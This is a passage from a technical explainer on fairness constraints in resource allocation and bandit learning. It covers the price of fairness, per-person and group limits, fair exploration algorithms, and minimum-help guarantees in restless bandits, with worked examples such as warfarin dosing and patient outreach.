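| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

A fund of $1 million for 100 people shows how the losses get so large. Suppose that 50 of them need $20,000 each, the other 50 need $1 million each, and a person's utility is the share of their need that the fund covers. The fund could meet the first 50 people's needs in full, for a total utility of 50. Under max-min fairness, the fund covers 1/51 of each person's need, and the total utility is less than 2 because almost all the money goes to the people who need $1 million each.

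Proportional fairness gives each person $10,000 here. In its worst case, ten people need $100,000 each and ninety need $1 million each. The grant then meets a tenth of the need of each of the ten and a hundredth of the need of each of the ninety. These fractions add up to 1.9, compared with 10 if the fund helped only the ten.

These bounds concern the benefits that people receive, whereas the running example measures what the system gains by violating their rights. By that measure, the worst case for a per-person limit is less severe. A 1% limit always lets the system keep 1% of what it would gain with no limit, so the loss compared with a summed budget cannot exceed 99%, however large the population. In the running example the loss is 75%, and it would still be 75% with a billion people if the proportions of the three types of people stayed the same.

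#### Why typical losses are smaller

The worst cases require many people who can be helped with few resources and many who need very large amounts. Cao and colleagues show that the loss can be even higher when people's maximum utilities differ, and highest when one person could benefit enormously and everyone else only slightly. Real problems may be far from these extremes. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found only a small price of fairness in the standard model of kidney exchange.

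When nobody is systematically harder to help than others, protecting the worst-off person in a large population can reduce the total benefit by almost nothing. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (Glazner and Leshem, 2026) studies how to assign N indivisible goods to N people, with each person's value for each good drawn independently from the same distribution. It asks whether everyone can get a good they value above some threshold. With high probability they can, once people have slightly more than ln N such goods on average. Among a million people, everyone can therefore get one of roughly their 14 favorite goods.

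If the values follow an exponential distribution, the worst-off person's value is about ln N − ln ln N. The highest possible average is about ln N + 0.58, so the loss is at most around 34% for 1,000 people, 22% for a million and 17% for 1.2 billion. It tends to zero, but very slowly. The proof covers distributions whose high values are not too extreme, and it relies on the values being independent. If the same people are expensive to help every time, as in the $1 million fund, a larger population doesn't reduce the loss. (Research on exploration in bandit problems measures a price of fairness between groups too.)

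With the exponential gains used earlier, adding a per-person limit to a fixed total also reduces the system's gain by a smaller percentage as the population grows. With a total of 10 and no other limit, the system violates the rights of the ten people with the highest gains. If it must also keep everyone's risk at or below 1%, it spreads the violations over the top 1,000. The average of the k highest gains is about ln(N/k) + 1, so the extra limit reduces the system's gain by 82% among 1,000 people, 37% among a million and 23% among 1.2 billion. The reduction shrinks because a large population contains many people whose gains are nearly as high as those of the top ten. But if the share of people with a gain above t falls only as 1/t³, extreme gains are more common, and the reduction is about 78% at every size.

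### Computing a billion limits

A billion per-person limits are easier to compute than they sound. Stored as 4-byte numbers, 1.2 billion multipliers take up 4.8 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. If each person's risk is decided separately, an optimizer can also apply one person's limit without using information about anyone else.

A summed budget links people together. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Billion-Scale Knapsack Problems*, describe a system at the Chinese company Ant Financial that allocates things such as loans and promotions among users. It has up to billions of limits for individual users and usually at most a few hundred shared ones. The basic algorithm repeats three steps:

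1. A central computer sends out the current price for each shared limit.
2. Many machines work in parallel, each choosing the best allocation for its own users at those prices and within those users' own limits.
3. The machines report how much of each shared budget their users consumed, and the central computer updates the prices in the same way as any other multiplier.

The machines never need to share information about individual users. For example, with a total limit of 10 and a 1% limit for each person, each machine would receive a single price and give a 1% risk to everyone whose gain is above it. Zhang and colleagues solved problems with a billion variables and a billion limits within an hour. The basic algorithm often exceeded the budgets, so they developed a version that searches for the lowest price at which total use stays within each budget. With one shared budget, its result falls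 short of the best possible by at most the profit from a single item. With several, it isn't guaranteed to converge, although in their tests the results were close to optimal and improved as the number of users grew.

Newer solvers use the same structure on graphics processors. In *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026), the amount of data the processors exchange at each step depends on the number of shared limits, not the number of individual decisions. Some of the evidence for such solvers comes from large synthetic examples, which *DuaLip-GPU Technical Report* (2026) uses because suitable public data are scarce.

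With per-group or tail limits, the work can also be done separately for each person once the shared penalty weights (and the tail limit's threshold) are set, as long as each decision affects only one person.

A language model doesn't meet that condition, because it uses the same parameters to respond to everyone. An update that protects one person's secrets may change its answers about thousands of others, so the machines cannot solve each person's problem separately. Some responses also affect several people at once, as when a message reveals that two people are having an affair. Per-person multipliers can still set how heavily the training algorithm weights each person's violations, but the updates have to balance everyone's limits together.

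The multipliers also require data about each person. Under a 1% limit, an observed violation raises a person's multiplier by 0.99 steps, and an observation without a violation lowers it by 0.01 steps, so it takes 99 observations without a violation to cancel one violation. For someone whom the system affects only a few times a year, the multiplier mostly reflects whether a violation happened to occur and is a poor measure of that person's risk.

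## Who bears the cost of exploration in bandit learning

A system that does not yet know which option is best has to try some that turn out worse, which bandit researchers call exploration. In a clinical trial, for example, some patients get the inferior drug while doctors learn which drug is better. Total regret is the reward that everyone together loses compared with always getting their best available option, and it corresponds to the summed violations. Receiving a worse option need not violate anyone's right, but an optimizer that minimizes total regret again determines who bears it.

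### Why one group does all the exploring

Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, give an example with two equally large groups, A and B, whose members arrive one at a time in random order. There are three options:

| Option | Average reward | Available to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A and B |
| 2 | 0.5 | A only |
| 3 | 0.7 | B only |

Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. Option 1 is worse for everyone, but the system can learn this only by trying it. Each trial gives a member of A 0.5 less reward on average, and a member of B 0.7 less. The system pools its results, so it learns as much from a trial in one group as from a trial in the other.

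If a group's best option is better than option 1 by Δ, the system needs about (2/Δ²) × ln T trials of option 1 to rule it out for that group, where T is the number of people who arrive. Group A needs 8 ln T trials and group B needs 4.1 ln T, because B's difference is larger and so easier to detect. If the groups share results, 8 ln T trials are enough for both. The total regret from these trials is 4 ln T if A's members do them all and 5.6 ln T if B's members do, so a system that minimizes total regret runs them all on A's members. Group A then loses as much as it would have lost alone, while group B, which would have lost about 2.9 ln T alone, loses almost nothing.

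The standard algorithm KL-UCB spares B without being programmed to do so. It gives each person the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the average reward so far plus a margin for uncertainty. The margin shrinks with every trial of the option and grows slowly between trials. Whenever the estimate for option 1 rises above about 0.5, the next member of A receives that option and the estimate falls again. The estimate therefore hardly ever reaches 0.7, the level at which B's members would receive option 1. In Baek and Farias's simulations, B's regret almost stopped growing after about 200 arrivals.

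The system ranks people as it did in the knapsack problem, but now it selects those who lose least per trial to experiment on. These are the people whose best option is poor, because they lose little when they get something worse.

### When a policy counts as unfair

Baek and Farias judge a policy by how much each group gains from sharing information. A group's gain is the regret it would have had alone minus the regret it actually has, divided by ln T, in the long run. They combine the gains into Nash welfare:

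Nash welfare = Σ log(gain of group g)

Maximizing this sum is proportional fairness applied to the gains. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that this is the only way to divide the gains from cooperation that satisfies four axioms, including that the division wastes nothing and treats identical parties alike. The logarithm of zero counts as minus infinity, so a policy gets the worst possible score if any group gains nothing.

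Their theorem shows that if one group's best option is worse than every other group's, every policy that minimizes long-run total regret gives that group a gain of zero, and Nash welfare is minus infinity. The proof follows the example. Trying an option that is best for nobody adds the least regret when it is tried on the group whose best option is worst, among the groups that can receive it. The group whose best option is worst overall is therefore the one where trying any inferior option open to it adds the least regret, so it does all the exploring it would have done alone.

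"Unfair" is a strong word for this result, since the group is no worse off in the long run than it would have been alone. People who think groups have no claim to benefit from each other's trials may not object. The theorem also covers cases where no policy could do better. If option 1 were A's best option, A's members would receive it anyway, and B would learn about it from their trials. B's trials could not help A in return, because B's members cannot try A's other option. Nash welfare would then be minus infinity under every policy.

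### Sharing the trials

The algorithm PF-UCB (proportionally fair UCB) is designed for cases where sharing is possible. When a person arrives, it takes these steps:

1. It estimates each option's average reward from the results so far.
2. Treating the estimates as correct, it calculates what share of each inferior option's trials each group should bear to maximize Nash welfare.
3. For every group, it finds the option with the highest optimistic estimate.
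4. If one of these options is available to the new arrival, and the arrival's group has not exceeded its share of that option's trials, the person receives it.
5. Otherwise the person receives the available option with the highest estimated average.

Baek and Farias prove that PF-UCB reaches the highest possible Nash welfare in the long run. In the example, their formulas assign 26% of the trials to B. The table gives long-run regret as a multiple of ln T, and its last row applies the same formulas to a different aim, which is to make the larger of the two regrets as small as possible:

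| Rule | A's regret | B's regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Minimize total regret | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Maximize Nash welfare (PF-UCB) | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Minimize the larger regret | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 |

In the long run, PF-UCB's total regret is 10% above the minimum. In the simulations it was 4.7% above after 3,000 arrivals.

The price can be higher with more groups. With G groups, PF-UCB keeps at least

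r × (2√G − 1)/G

of the regret that the groups could save by sharing information. Apart from the factor r, this is the earlier worst-case bound for proportional fairness. The factor compares the most that different groups could gain, and equals 1 if they could all gain equally. If every option is open either to all groups or to just one, the loss is never more than half. Baek and Farias also generated random problems with ten options, in which the median loss fell from 7.3% with 3 groups to 1.5% with 50. In problems where one group had access to every option and could benefit from everyone else's trials, it rose from 33% to 52%.

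### Learning the dose of warfarin

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can do serious harm. Baek and Farias used data on 5,700 patients whose doctors had found the right dose by trial and error. They divided the doses into low, medium and high, and fitted a model that uses features such as age, weight and genetic variants to predict which level suits a patient. They then used the model to calculate long-run regret under a version of the fair policy that takes such features into account, without simulating the treatment of individual patients.

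They grouped the patients by race, with three groups that they label A, B and C, and then separately by age:

| Rule | Race A | Race B | Race C | All races | Under 70 | 70 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 25.6 | 74.8 | 78.6 | 179.1 | 164.7 | 78.0 | 242.8 |
| Minimize total regret | 1.9 | 5.6 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 151.6 | 23.2 | 174.8 |
| Maximize Nash welfare | 0.0 | 25.4 | 54.0 | 79.4 | 149.3 | 29.3 | 178.7 |

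Minimizing total regret places 90% of it on race C, whose regret falls by only 7.6 when the groups share information, while race B's falls by 69.2. The fair policy more than triples race C's reduction, to 24.6, and raises total regret by only 1%. It has a smaller effect when patients are grouped by age, increasing the reduction for patients under 70 from 13.1 to 15.4 and raising total regret by 2%. Age is one of the model's features, so patients from different age groups never have the same profile, and sharing information between the groups helps less.

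Under the fair policy, race C still bears 68% of the regret and race A bears none. Nash welfare compares each group with how it would have done alone, so it does not require equal burdens. The figures are also group totals, so without the size of each group they do not show which group's patients face the greatest average risk. A limit on each group's average would control that risk.

### Minimizing the largest group regret

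Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, aim to make the largest group regret as small as possible. In their model, one person from every group arrives in each round, and all groups see all the results. Their algorithm, Col-UCB, first tries every option a minimum number of times. In each later round it does the following:

1. For each group, it lists the options that could still be the group's best, given the uncertainty. A group with only one candidate left needs no more exploration of its own.
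2. It divides the trials of the remaining candidates among the groups so that even the option with the fewest new trials gets as many as possible. Each group's estimated loss in the round has to stay under a common ceiling.
3. Each group follows this plan with the probabilities it specifies, and otherwise takes the option that looks best.

The ceiling is proportional to 1/√P, where P is the number of trials of the least-tried candidate. It works as a per-group limit that tightens as evidence accumulates, and it exempts groups from trials that would cause them large losses.

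In the worst case, the largest regret under Col-UCB is within a factor of about (log T)² of the best that any algorithm can achieve over T rounds. Groups gain more from sharing when their options overlap more. If each group has its own k options, sharing doesn't help, and the largest regret is of order √(kT). If all G groups have the same k options, it is of order √(kT/G), so with 100 groups it is about a tenth as large.

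Partial overlap usually helps less, because a group with much better options elsewhere loses a lot when it tests something for others. Blanchard and Goyal bound the largest regret at order T^(2/3)/N^(1/3) when at least N groups per option can help explore any set of options, and N is at least about √T. Halving this bound takes eight times as many groups. Specific problems can be much easier, since only options close to the best for some group need wide sharing.

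Minimizing the largest regret can leave a group worse off than it would be alone. If the three averages in the two-group example were 0, 0.2 and 0.9, A alone would have a regret of 10 ln T and B alone 2.2 ln T. Minimizing the larger regret would give each group a regret of 8.2 ln T, almost four times what B would have alone. Maximizing Nash welfare would give A a regret of 9.8 ln T and B 1.1 ln T, so A would gain very little. The choice between the two rules depends on whether a group that can learn with little regret owes help to one that cannot.

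### Equal average costs

Designers could instead set explicit limits on what each group bears. Regret is hard to limit this way, because a system cannot measure it before it has identified the best option. It can measure other things, such as the money it spends on each person.

Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues (2023), in *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*, study a system that learns while it spends from limited budgets. Their motivating case is a program that offers people rideshare assistance or transportation vouchers. It has a total budget, and spending must also satisfy

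|average spending on group g − average spending on everyone| ≤ τ

for every group. Spending benefits the recipient here, but the same formula could equalize average harm. To turn it into ordinary budget limits, Chzhen and colleagues use two limits for each group, one against spending too much and one against spending too little.

The tolerance τ cannot usefully be very small. Even a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of help would produce differences between groups by luck. Over T people, these differences are of order √T in total, or 1/√T per person, so a much stricter tolerance would often reject a perfectly fair lottery. But earlier methods needed far looser ones. Most assumed a total tolerance proportional to T. Some could handle T^(3/4), and one reached √T only when people fell into finitely many types. For a million people and costs between 0 and 1, the differences are large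 (leaving out constants and logarithms):

| Total tolerance | Amount | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(3/4) | 31,623 | 0.032 |
| 5% of T | 50,000 | 0.05 |

With a tolerance of 5% of T, the system could favor one group by 0.05 per person indefinitely. With a tolerance of T^(3/4), the permitted gap per person shrinks as more people arrive, but after a million people it is still about 30 times what chance alone would produce.

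Chzhen and colleagues' algorithm reaches a tolerance close to √T by applying multipliers to optimistic estimates of rewards and costs. It aims slightly below the true limits to leave room for chance. If costs still exceed the limits by too much, it doubles the step size for updating the multipliers and starts again. With high probability, the actual costs stay within every limit, not just the expected costs. The regret is of order √T multiplied by one plus the size of the optimal multipliers, so it is larger when meeting the limits requires giving up more reward. In a simulation of the transportation program, a fixed step size of 0.01 failed to keep spending within budget. The adaptive version started at 0.01, doubled it twice and then stayed at 0.04.

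The method requires the system to have each person's group label before it makes a decision. Like the other group limits, the method controls only the average within each group.

### Pooled guarantees and who pays for them

A guarantee to one set of people can leave another worse off. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) considers a movie platform that promises each content provider a minimum revenue, summed over all movie categories. The providers are the options the algorithm chooses among, and users are worse off when the guarantee leads it to show them a less suitable movie.

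Suppose comedy fans and action fans are equally numerous. Provider 1's movies have a reward of 1 in both categories, while provider 2's have a reward of 0.9 in comedy and 0.4 in action. The reward is also the provider's revenue, and the platform guarantees provider 2 an average of 0.18 per user:

| Guarantee to provider 2 | Comedy fans who get its movies | Action fans who get its movies | Loss per comedy fan | Loss per action fan |
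|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 on average over all users | 40% | 0% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.18 on average in each category | 20% | 45% | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The optimizer uses only comedy fans to meet the pooled guarantee, because they lose least per unit of revenue. A separate guarantee for each category halves comedy fans' loss but imposes a much larger loss on action fans, and the average loss over all users rises from 0.02 to 0.145. Pooling also singles out one group, but it is much easier to defend than the summed budget that sacrifices the 20 minority members, because comedy fans lose little. This defense fails if the platform underestimates how much comedy fans dislike the substitute.

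A higher guarantee would eventually affect the action fans as well. Above 0.45, comedy fans alone could not supply enough revenue, and above 0.65 even showing everyone provider 2's movies would not be enough. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe the same progression, in which meeting the guarantee first takes a small sacrifice, then a large one, and finally becomes impossible. They also point out that guarantees for each category split the task into separate, simpler learning problems. Under a pooled guarantee, the system has to learn both which provider is better in a category and by how much.

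While the system is learning, its mistakes can fall on the users or on the providers. Ben Yahmed and colleagues propose one algorithm for each case:

- OLP uses optimistic estimates of what each provider will earn. The users' regret grows only like (log T)², but the providers' shortfalls can grow like √T.
- OPLP uses cautious estimates of the providers' earnings whenever it can find a plan that satisfies them. The shortfalls then grow only like (log T)², and the users' regret can grow like √T.

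Surpluses count as zero when the shortfalls are added up, so a good period for a provider cannot offset a bad one. A proof also shows that, for problems close to one particular example, no algorithm can always keep regret and shortfalls together below order √T. Designers can therefore shift these losses between users and providers but cannot always avoid them.

Pooling can also leave small groups with the wrong treatment after the learning ends. In *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study trials to find the best treatment for each subgroup of patients. They limit the average probability of choosing the wrong treatment, weighting each subgroup by its size, so larger subgroups require more accuracy. As with other average limits, a small enough subgroup could be certain to get the wrong treatment without exceeding the limit. They also require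 that each treatment go to a minimum share of patients in each subgroup. This ensures some evidence about every subgroup but can give more patients inferior treatments during the trial.

### Early arrivals and other individuals

Even when a group bears a fair share of the regret, its members can bear very unequal amounts. When the system in the two-group example minimizes total regret, members of A receive option 1 about 8 ln t times in the first t arrivals. After a million arrivals, this is about 110 trials, half of them among the first 1,000 people. About one in 9 of A's first 500 members therefore receives option 1, compared with about one in 9,000 of its later members. PF-UCB moves some of these trials to B, but mostly to B's early arrivals.

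Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, treat every arrival as a separate person. They note that an algorithm can have the best possible average regret in the long run even if a sizable fraction of early users can expect no reward at all. If m_t is the expected reward of the t-th person, they measure welfare as

((1/T) × Σ m_t^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the expected reward of the worst-off person.

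Moderate protection for individuals adds little regret. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) measures regret with the geometric mean and proves a bound of order √(k log T / T) for k options, the same as its algorithm's bound for average regret. Strict protection adds much more. For p below −1, Sarkar and colleagues prove that regret is at least of order √(k^|p| / T) in the worst case. With ten options and p = −3, this is ten times the usual √(k/T), so it takes about 100 times as many people to reach the same regret. Their algorithm, which comes close to this bound, first looks for any option that is reliably better than nothing. It then pairs risky trials with that option so that nobody's expected reward falls too low.

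*Fiduciary Bandits* (2019) proposes a more direct guarantee that each person can expect at least as much from the system as from the default option they would have chosen without it. The system can still try options it expects to be worse than the default, but only after it has found a better one. If the default is worth 0.5 and the system has found an option worth 0.8, it can give people an uncertain option with an expected value of 0.3 up to 60% of the time and the 0.8 option the rest of the time.

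People can also object that the system treated someone very similar differently. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, give the example of a lender that approves one applicant and rejects another with a nearly identical financial profile. Group-level rules do not prevent this. Xue and colleagues require that

|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

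where p(x) is the probability that a person with features x receives a given option. With L = 5, two applicants whose profiles differ by 0.01 can have chances that differ by at most five percentage points. The system then has to randomize near the boundary between approval and rejection, and some people get the option that is worse for them even when the system knows which one is better.

This rule also slows learning when people have many features. With six features, regret over T people, relative to the best policy that obeys the rule, grows like T^(4/5) instead of √T. For a million people, this is about 63,000 instead of 1,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The rule equalizes the chances of similar people but doesn't limit anyone's risk, so people who are similar to each other can all still have a high chance of getting the worse option.

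The default guarantee and the similarity rule both concern people's prospects, not what they end up receiving. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) instead studies welfare along the sequence of choices the system actually makes.

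## Minimum guarantees when help is scarce

A nurse who can call only 10 of 100 patients a day has to choose among patients instead of treatments, so the patients become the options in the bandit problem. Negative rights do not entitle anyone to a call, but many people also believe in positive rights, such as a right to medical care, and a health program may owe all its patients some attention. If so, leaving a patient without help is a violation. A program that maximizes total benefit concentrates these violations on the patients who would benefit less, because it calls those who would benefit most.

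### Never favoring a worse candidate

In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) consider a system that chooses among candidates, such as loan applicants, while it is still learning how good each one is. They call the system fair if, with high probability, it never in any round gives one candidate a higher chance of being chosen than another whose expected reward is at least as high. Equally good candidates therefore get equal chances.

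A lender that knew every applicant's expected reward could obey this rule without losing any reward, by choosing the best applicant, but one that is still learning gives up some reward to obey it. While the lender cannot tell from the data which of two candidates is better, it has to give them equal chances, since favoring either might mean favoring the worse one. These ties also form chains. If A might be no better than B, and B might be no better than C, all three need the same chance, even when A is clearly better than C. Joseph and colleagues prove that with k candidates, a fair system can need on the order of k³ rounds to do meaningfully better than it did at the start, whereas a system without the rule needs on the order of k. For 10 candidates, this is 1,000 rounds instead of 10, ignoring constant factors.

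The rule protects a good candidate from losing out because of a few unlucky early results. It does not guarantee anyone help, since a system that has identified the best candidate can choose that candidate every time, and it does not require equal selection rates between groups. Merit here means expected reward, which in a health program is the benefit of a call, so a very ill patient whom a call would hardly help ranks below a healthier one whom it would help a lot.

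Researchers still use merit rules. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) adopts one because a policy with low total regret can repeatedly disadvantage the same options. But a merit rule prevents this only when the disadvantaged options are at least as good as the favored ones.

### A minimum share for each person

*Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2019) guarantees each option a minimum fraction of the rounds. The algorithm tracks a "debt" to each option. If the minimum is 5%, the debt grows by 0.05 each round and falls by 1 when the system chooses that option, so one selection offsets 20 rounds of growth. The algorithm considers both the debts and the estimated rewards when choosing, so a neglected option is eventually chosen. The debt behaves like a per-person multiplier because it rises while the person's guarantee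 is not being met.

A long-run guarantee still allows a long wait at the beginning. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires the minimum share to hold at every point in time, up to a small tolerance. With a standard learning algorithm, the system's regret, meaning its total loss relative to the best policy that also respects the shares, eventually stops growing. The guaranteed selections probably help, since they keep supplying information about every option. The loss relative to a policy with no minimum shares keeps growing, because the system must keep choosing inferior options at a fixed rate.

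Sometimes a minimum guarantee doesn't lower performance. *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers two options and two situations. If each option is better in one situation and the situations are equally common, the best policy already chooses each option half the time, so any minimum share below 50% has no effect on performance. If one option is better only in a situation that arises 10% of the time, a minimum above 10% for that option lowers performance. If it is never better, any minimum lowers performance.

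A minimum share does not determine when the person gets help. An optimizer will help that person when doing so reduces reward the least, which may not be when the person needs it most.

### Why the Whittle index neglects people

Patients' health changes whether or not anybody calls them. Restless bandits model this by giving each person a state, such as taking their medication or not. The probability that the state changes depends on whether the person gets help. The system can help k of N people in each round and earns one point for each person in the good state.

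Finding the best policy is intractable in general, so most systems use an approximation that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. It gives the system a hypothetical subsidy each time it leaves a person alone. The person's Whittle index is the lowest subsidy at which leaving them alone is as good as helping them. The system calculates each person's index separately and helps the k people with the highest indices. The index plays the same role as the ratio g_i / c_i in the knapsack problem, but it includes effects on later rounds and changes with the person's state. The method requires that if leaving someone alone is best at one subsidy, it is also best at any higher subsidy. Under some further conditions, the method comes close to the best policy when there are many people.

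As an example, take three patients who have all stopped taking their medication. If the system looks only one round ahead, it ranks them by the last column:

| Patient | Chance of resuming without a call | With a call | Benefit of the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 3 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |

Patient 3 has the worst prospects and comes last.

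Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated a system that could help 10 of 100 people in each of 1,000 rounds. Under the Whittle index, almost 50% never got help, and 30% got it more than 50 times. The other 20% got help at most 50 times each, or about 1,000 times together, so the favored 30 people received around 9,000 of the 10,000 interventions. That is an average of 300 each, compared with 100 under an equal division. Neglect can also reinforce itself, because people without help tend to slip into the bad state, and if help does little for them there, their index falls further.

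This outcome is compatible with a merit rule if merit means the benefit of being helped. *Towards Soft Fairness in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), by the same two researchers, proposes a merit rule that spreads help more widely by making each person's chance of selection proportional to e^(c × benefit), where the designer picks the number c. For the three patients above and one call, the chances are 49%, 27% and 24% with c = 2, and 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1% with c = 20. The order is the same in both cases, so patient 3's protection comes from the choice of c, not the merit rule.

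### Two visits in every 50 rounds

Li and Varakantham's first paper addresses this by guaranteeing each person at least η interventions in every period of L rounds, with η = 2 and L = 50. The system ranks people by the Whittle index as usual, but when someone is about to miss their minimum, they replace the lowest-ranked person in the top 10. Everybody is therefore due at least 40 interventions over 1,000 rounds.

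Such a guarantee is possible only if the budget is large enough. Li and Varakantham give the condition

k × L > N × (η − 1)

which holds easily here, since 10 × 50 = 500 and 100 × 1 = 100. But the condition is too weak. Two interventions for each of 100 people take 200 interventions, so k × L has to be at least about N × η:

| Length of period | Interventions available | Needed for two each | Share of the budget |
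|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 150 | 200 | 133% |
| 30 rounds | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 50 rounds | 500 | 200 | 40% |

With periods of 30 and 50 rounds, the repaired method produced more benefit than choosing people at random or by their immediate gain. With 15 rounds, the guarantee reduced the benefit significantly, which Li and Varakantham attribute to its strictness. Their condition is satisfied at 15 rounds (150 is more than 100), but no system could give everyone two interventions in that time. The large loss at 15 rounds therefore occurred under a guarantee that could not be met for everyone. Li and Varakantham also measured benefit against an "oracle" that knows everybody's current state and ignores fairness, so part of any gap comes from the method's more limited information.

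Li and Varakantham prove that, under certain conditions on how people's states change, when the system would help someone only to meet the guarantee, it does best to wait until the last possible moment. That person can go 48 rounds without help and then get two interventions in a row. Waiting can also break the guarantee. If 50 people have had no help by the end of round 48, they need 100 interventions in the next two rounds, but the system can provide only 20 in that time. The proof considers one person at a time and doesn't account for this congestion, so a working system would have to start earlier.

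The guarantee also has a regional version, which requires at least η interventions per period in each region. This is much weaker, since all the visits to a village could go to the same person.

### A minimum chance in every round

Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021), in *Planning to Fairly Allocate*, asked whether the Whittle index itself could be changed so that everyone gets help within a set number of rounds. They concluded that it could not, because whether one person makes the top k depends on everybody else's index, and the method works by treating people separately. (Li and Varakantham leave the index alone and override the ranking.) Their own policy, ProbFair, is a weighted lottery that repeats every round:

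1. For each person, it works out how the share of time they spend in the good state depends on their chance of help per round.
2. It picks the chances that maximize the total time in the good state, with every chance between a floor and a ceiling and all of them adding up to k.
3. In each round, it draws exactly k people in a way that gives each person their assigned chance.

Suppose the system can call one of two patients in each round. Without calls, both have a 10% chance of moving from the bad state to the good one and a 70% chance of staying in the good one, so each spends 25% of the time there. A call raises these chances to 50% and 90% for patient A, but only to 20% and 80% for patient B. The formula that Herlihy and colleagues use for the long-run average gives these results:

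| Floor | Chance of a call, A and B | A's time in the good state | B's time in the good state | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% and 0% | 83% | 25% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% and 10% | 79% | 27.5% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% and 50% | 60% | 37.5% | 81% |

The 10% floor does little for patient B, but it also reduces the total benefit only slightly. Herlihy and colleagues deliberately chose this kind of guarantee. They aim for equal access to help rather than equal results, partly because equalizing results could greatly reduce the total benefit when some patients are much harder to help.

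For some people, each increase in the chance of help brings more benefit than the last. Herlihy and colleagues prove that at most one of these people needs a chance strictly between the floor and the ceiling. This is the knapsack pattern again, except that the people at the bottom get the floor instead of nothing.

Guaranteeing each person a minimum chance of help leaves more to luck than guaranteeing a minimum number of interventions. A 4% chance per round averages two interventions in 50 rounds, but a person with that chance has a 13% probability of getting no help in those rounds and a 40% probability of getting it fewer than twice.

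#### Patients with sleep apnea

Herlihy and colleagues tested ProbFair on simulated patients with obstructive sleep apnea. The standard treatment is a machine that keeps the airway open at night, but 30% to 40% of patients do not use it enough. In the simulation, which was based on a published model of patients' behavior, patients were in the good state if they used the machine for at least four hours a night. The interventions represented support such as phone calls, which add about 0.7 hours of use a night. Each group had 100 patients, and the system could help 20 of them in each of 180 rounds.

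Across 10 groups with different shares of patients who tend not to use the machine, ProbFair kept an average of 80% of the benefit that the Whittle index achieved. Its distribution of interventions was 60% as far from even as the Whittle index's. Most of the lost benefit probably comes from the floor. Some could also be lost because ProbFair does not use patients' current states, but when Herlihy and colleagues removed the floor in a separate test, ProbFair kept 97% of the benefit.

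They also compared ProbFair with firm guarantees, using 100 artificial people whose responses to help they generated at random:

| Policy | Benefit kept | Distance from an even distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 100% | 100% |
| ProbFair, at least a 10% chance per round | 81% | 60% |
| Whittle index, with help at least once every 10 rounds | 82% | 53% |
| Everyone in turn | 57% | 0% |

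The firm guarantee in the third row reserves places at random points in each period for people who have not yet had help. It has not been proved close to optimal, but here it spread help more evenly than ProbFair and kept about as much benefit. A program that can track when it last helped each person therefore has little reason to guarantee only a minimum chance of help.

### Giving more weight to the worst-off

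A designer can also protect people through the objective instead of a guarantee. The generalized Gini function sorts people's outcomes from lowest to highest and takes a weighted average:

w₁ × lowest + w₂ × second lowest + …

The weights add up to 1 and never increase along the list. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight on w₁ gives the outcome of the worst-off person. (Equal weights on the lowest few outcomes and zero on the rest give a tail average.)

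With three people and each weight half the one before, the weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Outcomes of 9, 6 and 0 then score

(4 × 0 + 2 × 6 + 1 × 9) / 7 = 3

although their average is 5. Outcomes of 5, 4 and 3 average only 4 but score 25/7, or about 3.6, so the function prefers them. If everyone has 4, the score is 4. The weighted score can never exceed the average, and it equals the average when everybody has the same outcome.

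*Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues, 2024) applies this function to a more general version of restless bandits. In a weakly coupled decision process, each person has their own states and actions, and people affect each other only through limits on shared resources. It can include several kinds of help and several budgets.

They prove that fairness doesn't require a lower average outcome when all the individuals are identical. Randomly shuffling people's labels before applying a policy makes everybody's expected outcome equal to the policy's old average, so the Gini score rises to that average. No policy can score higher than the highest achievable average, so a policy that maximizes the average and ignores labels also maximizes the Gini score, whatever the weights.

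This also makes the problem much smaller, because the system has to track only how many people are in each state. For 100 people with three possible states, there are 5,151 possible sets of counts, compared with about 5 × 10^47 ways to assign a state to each named person.

The theorem covers only expected outcomes, so a policy that ignores labels may still keep neglecting anyone who falls into a state where help does little.

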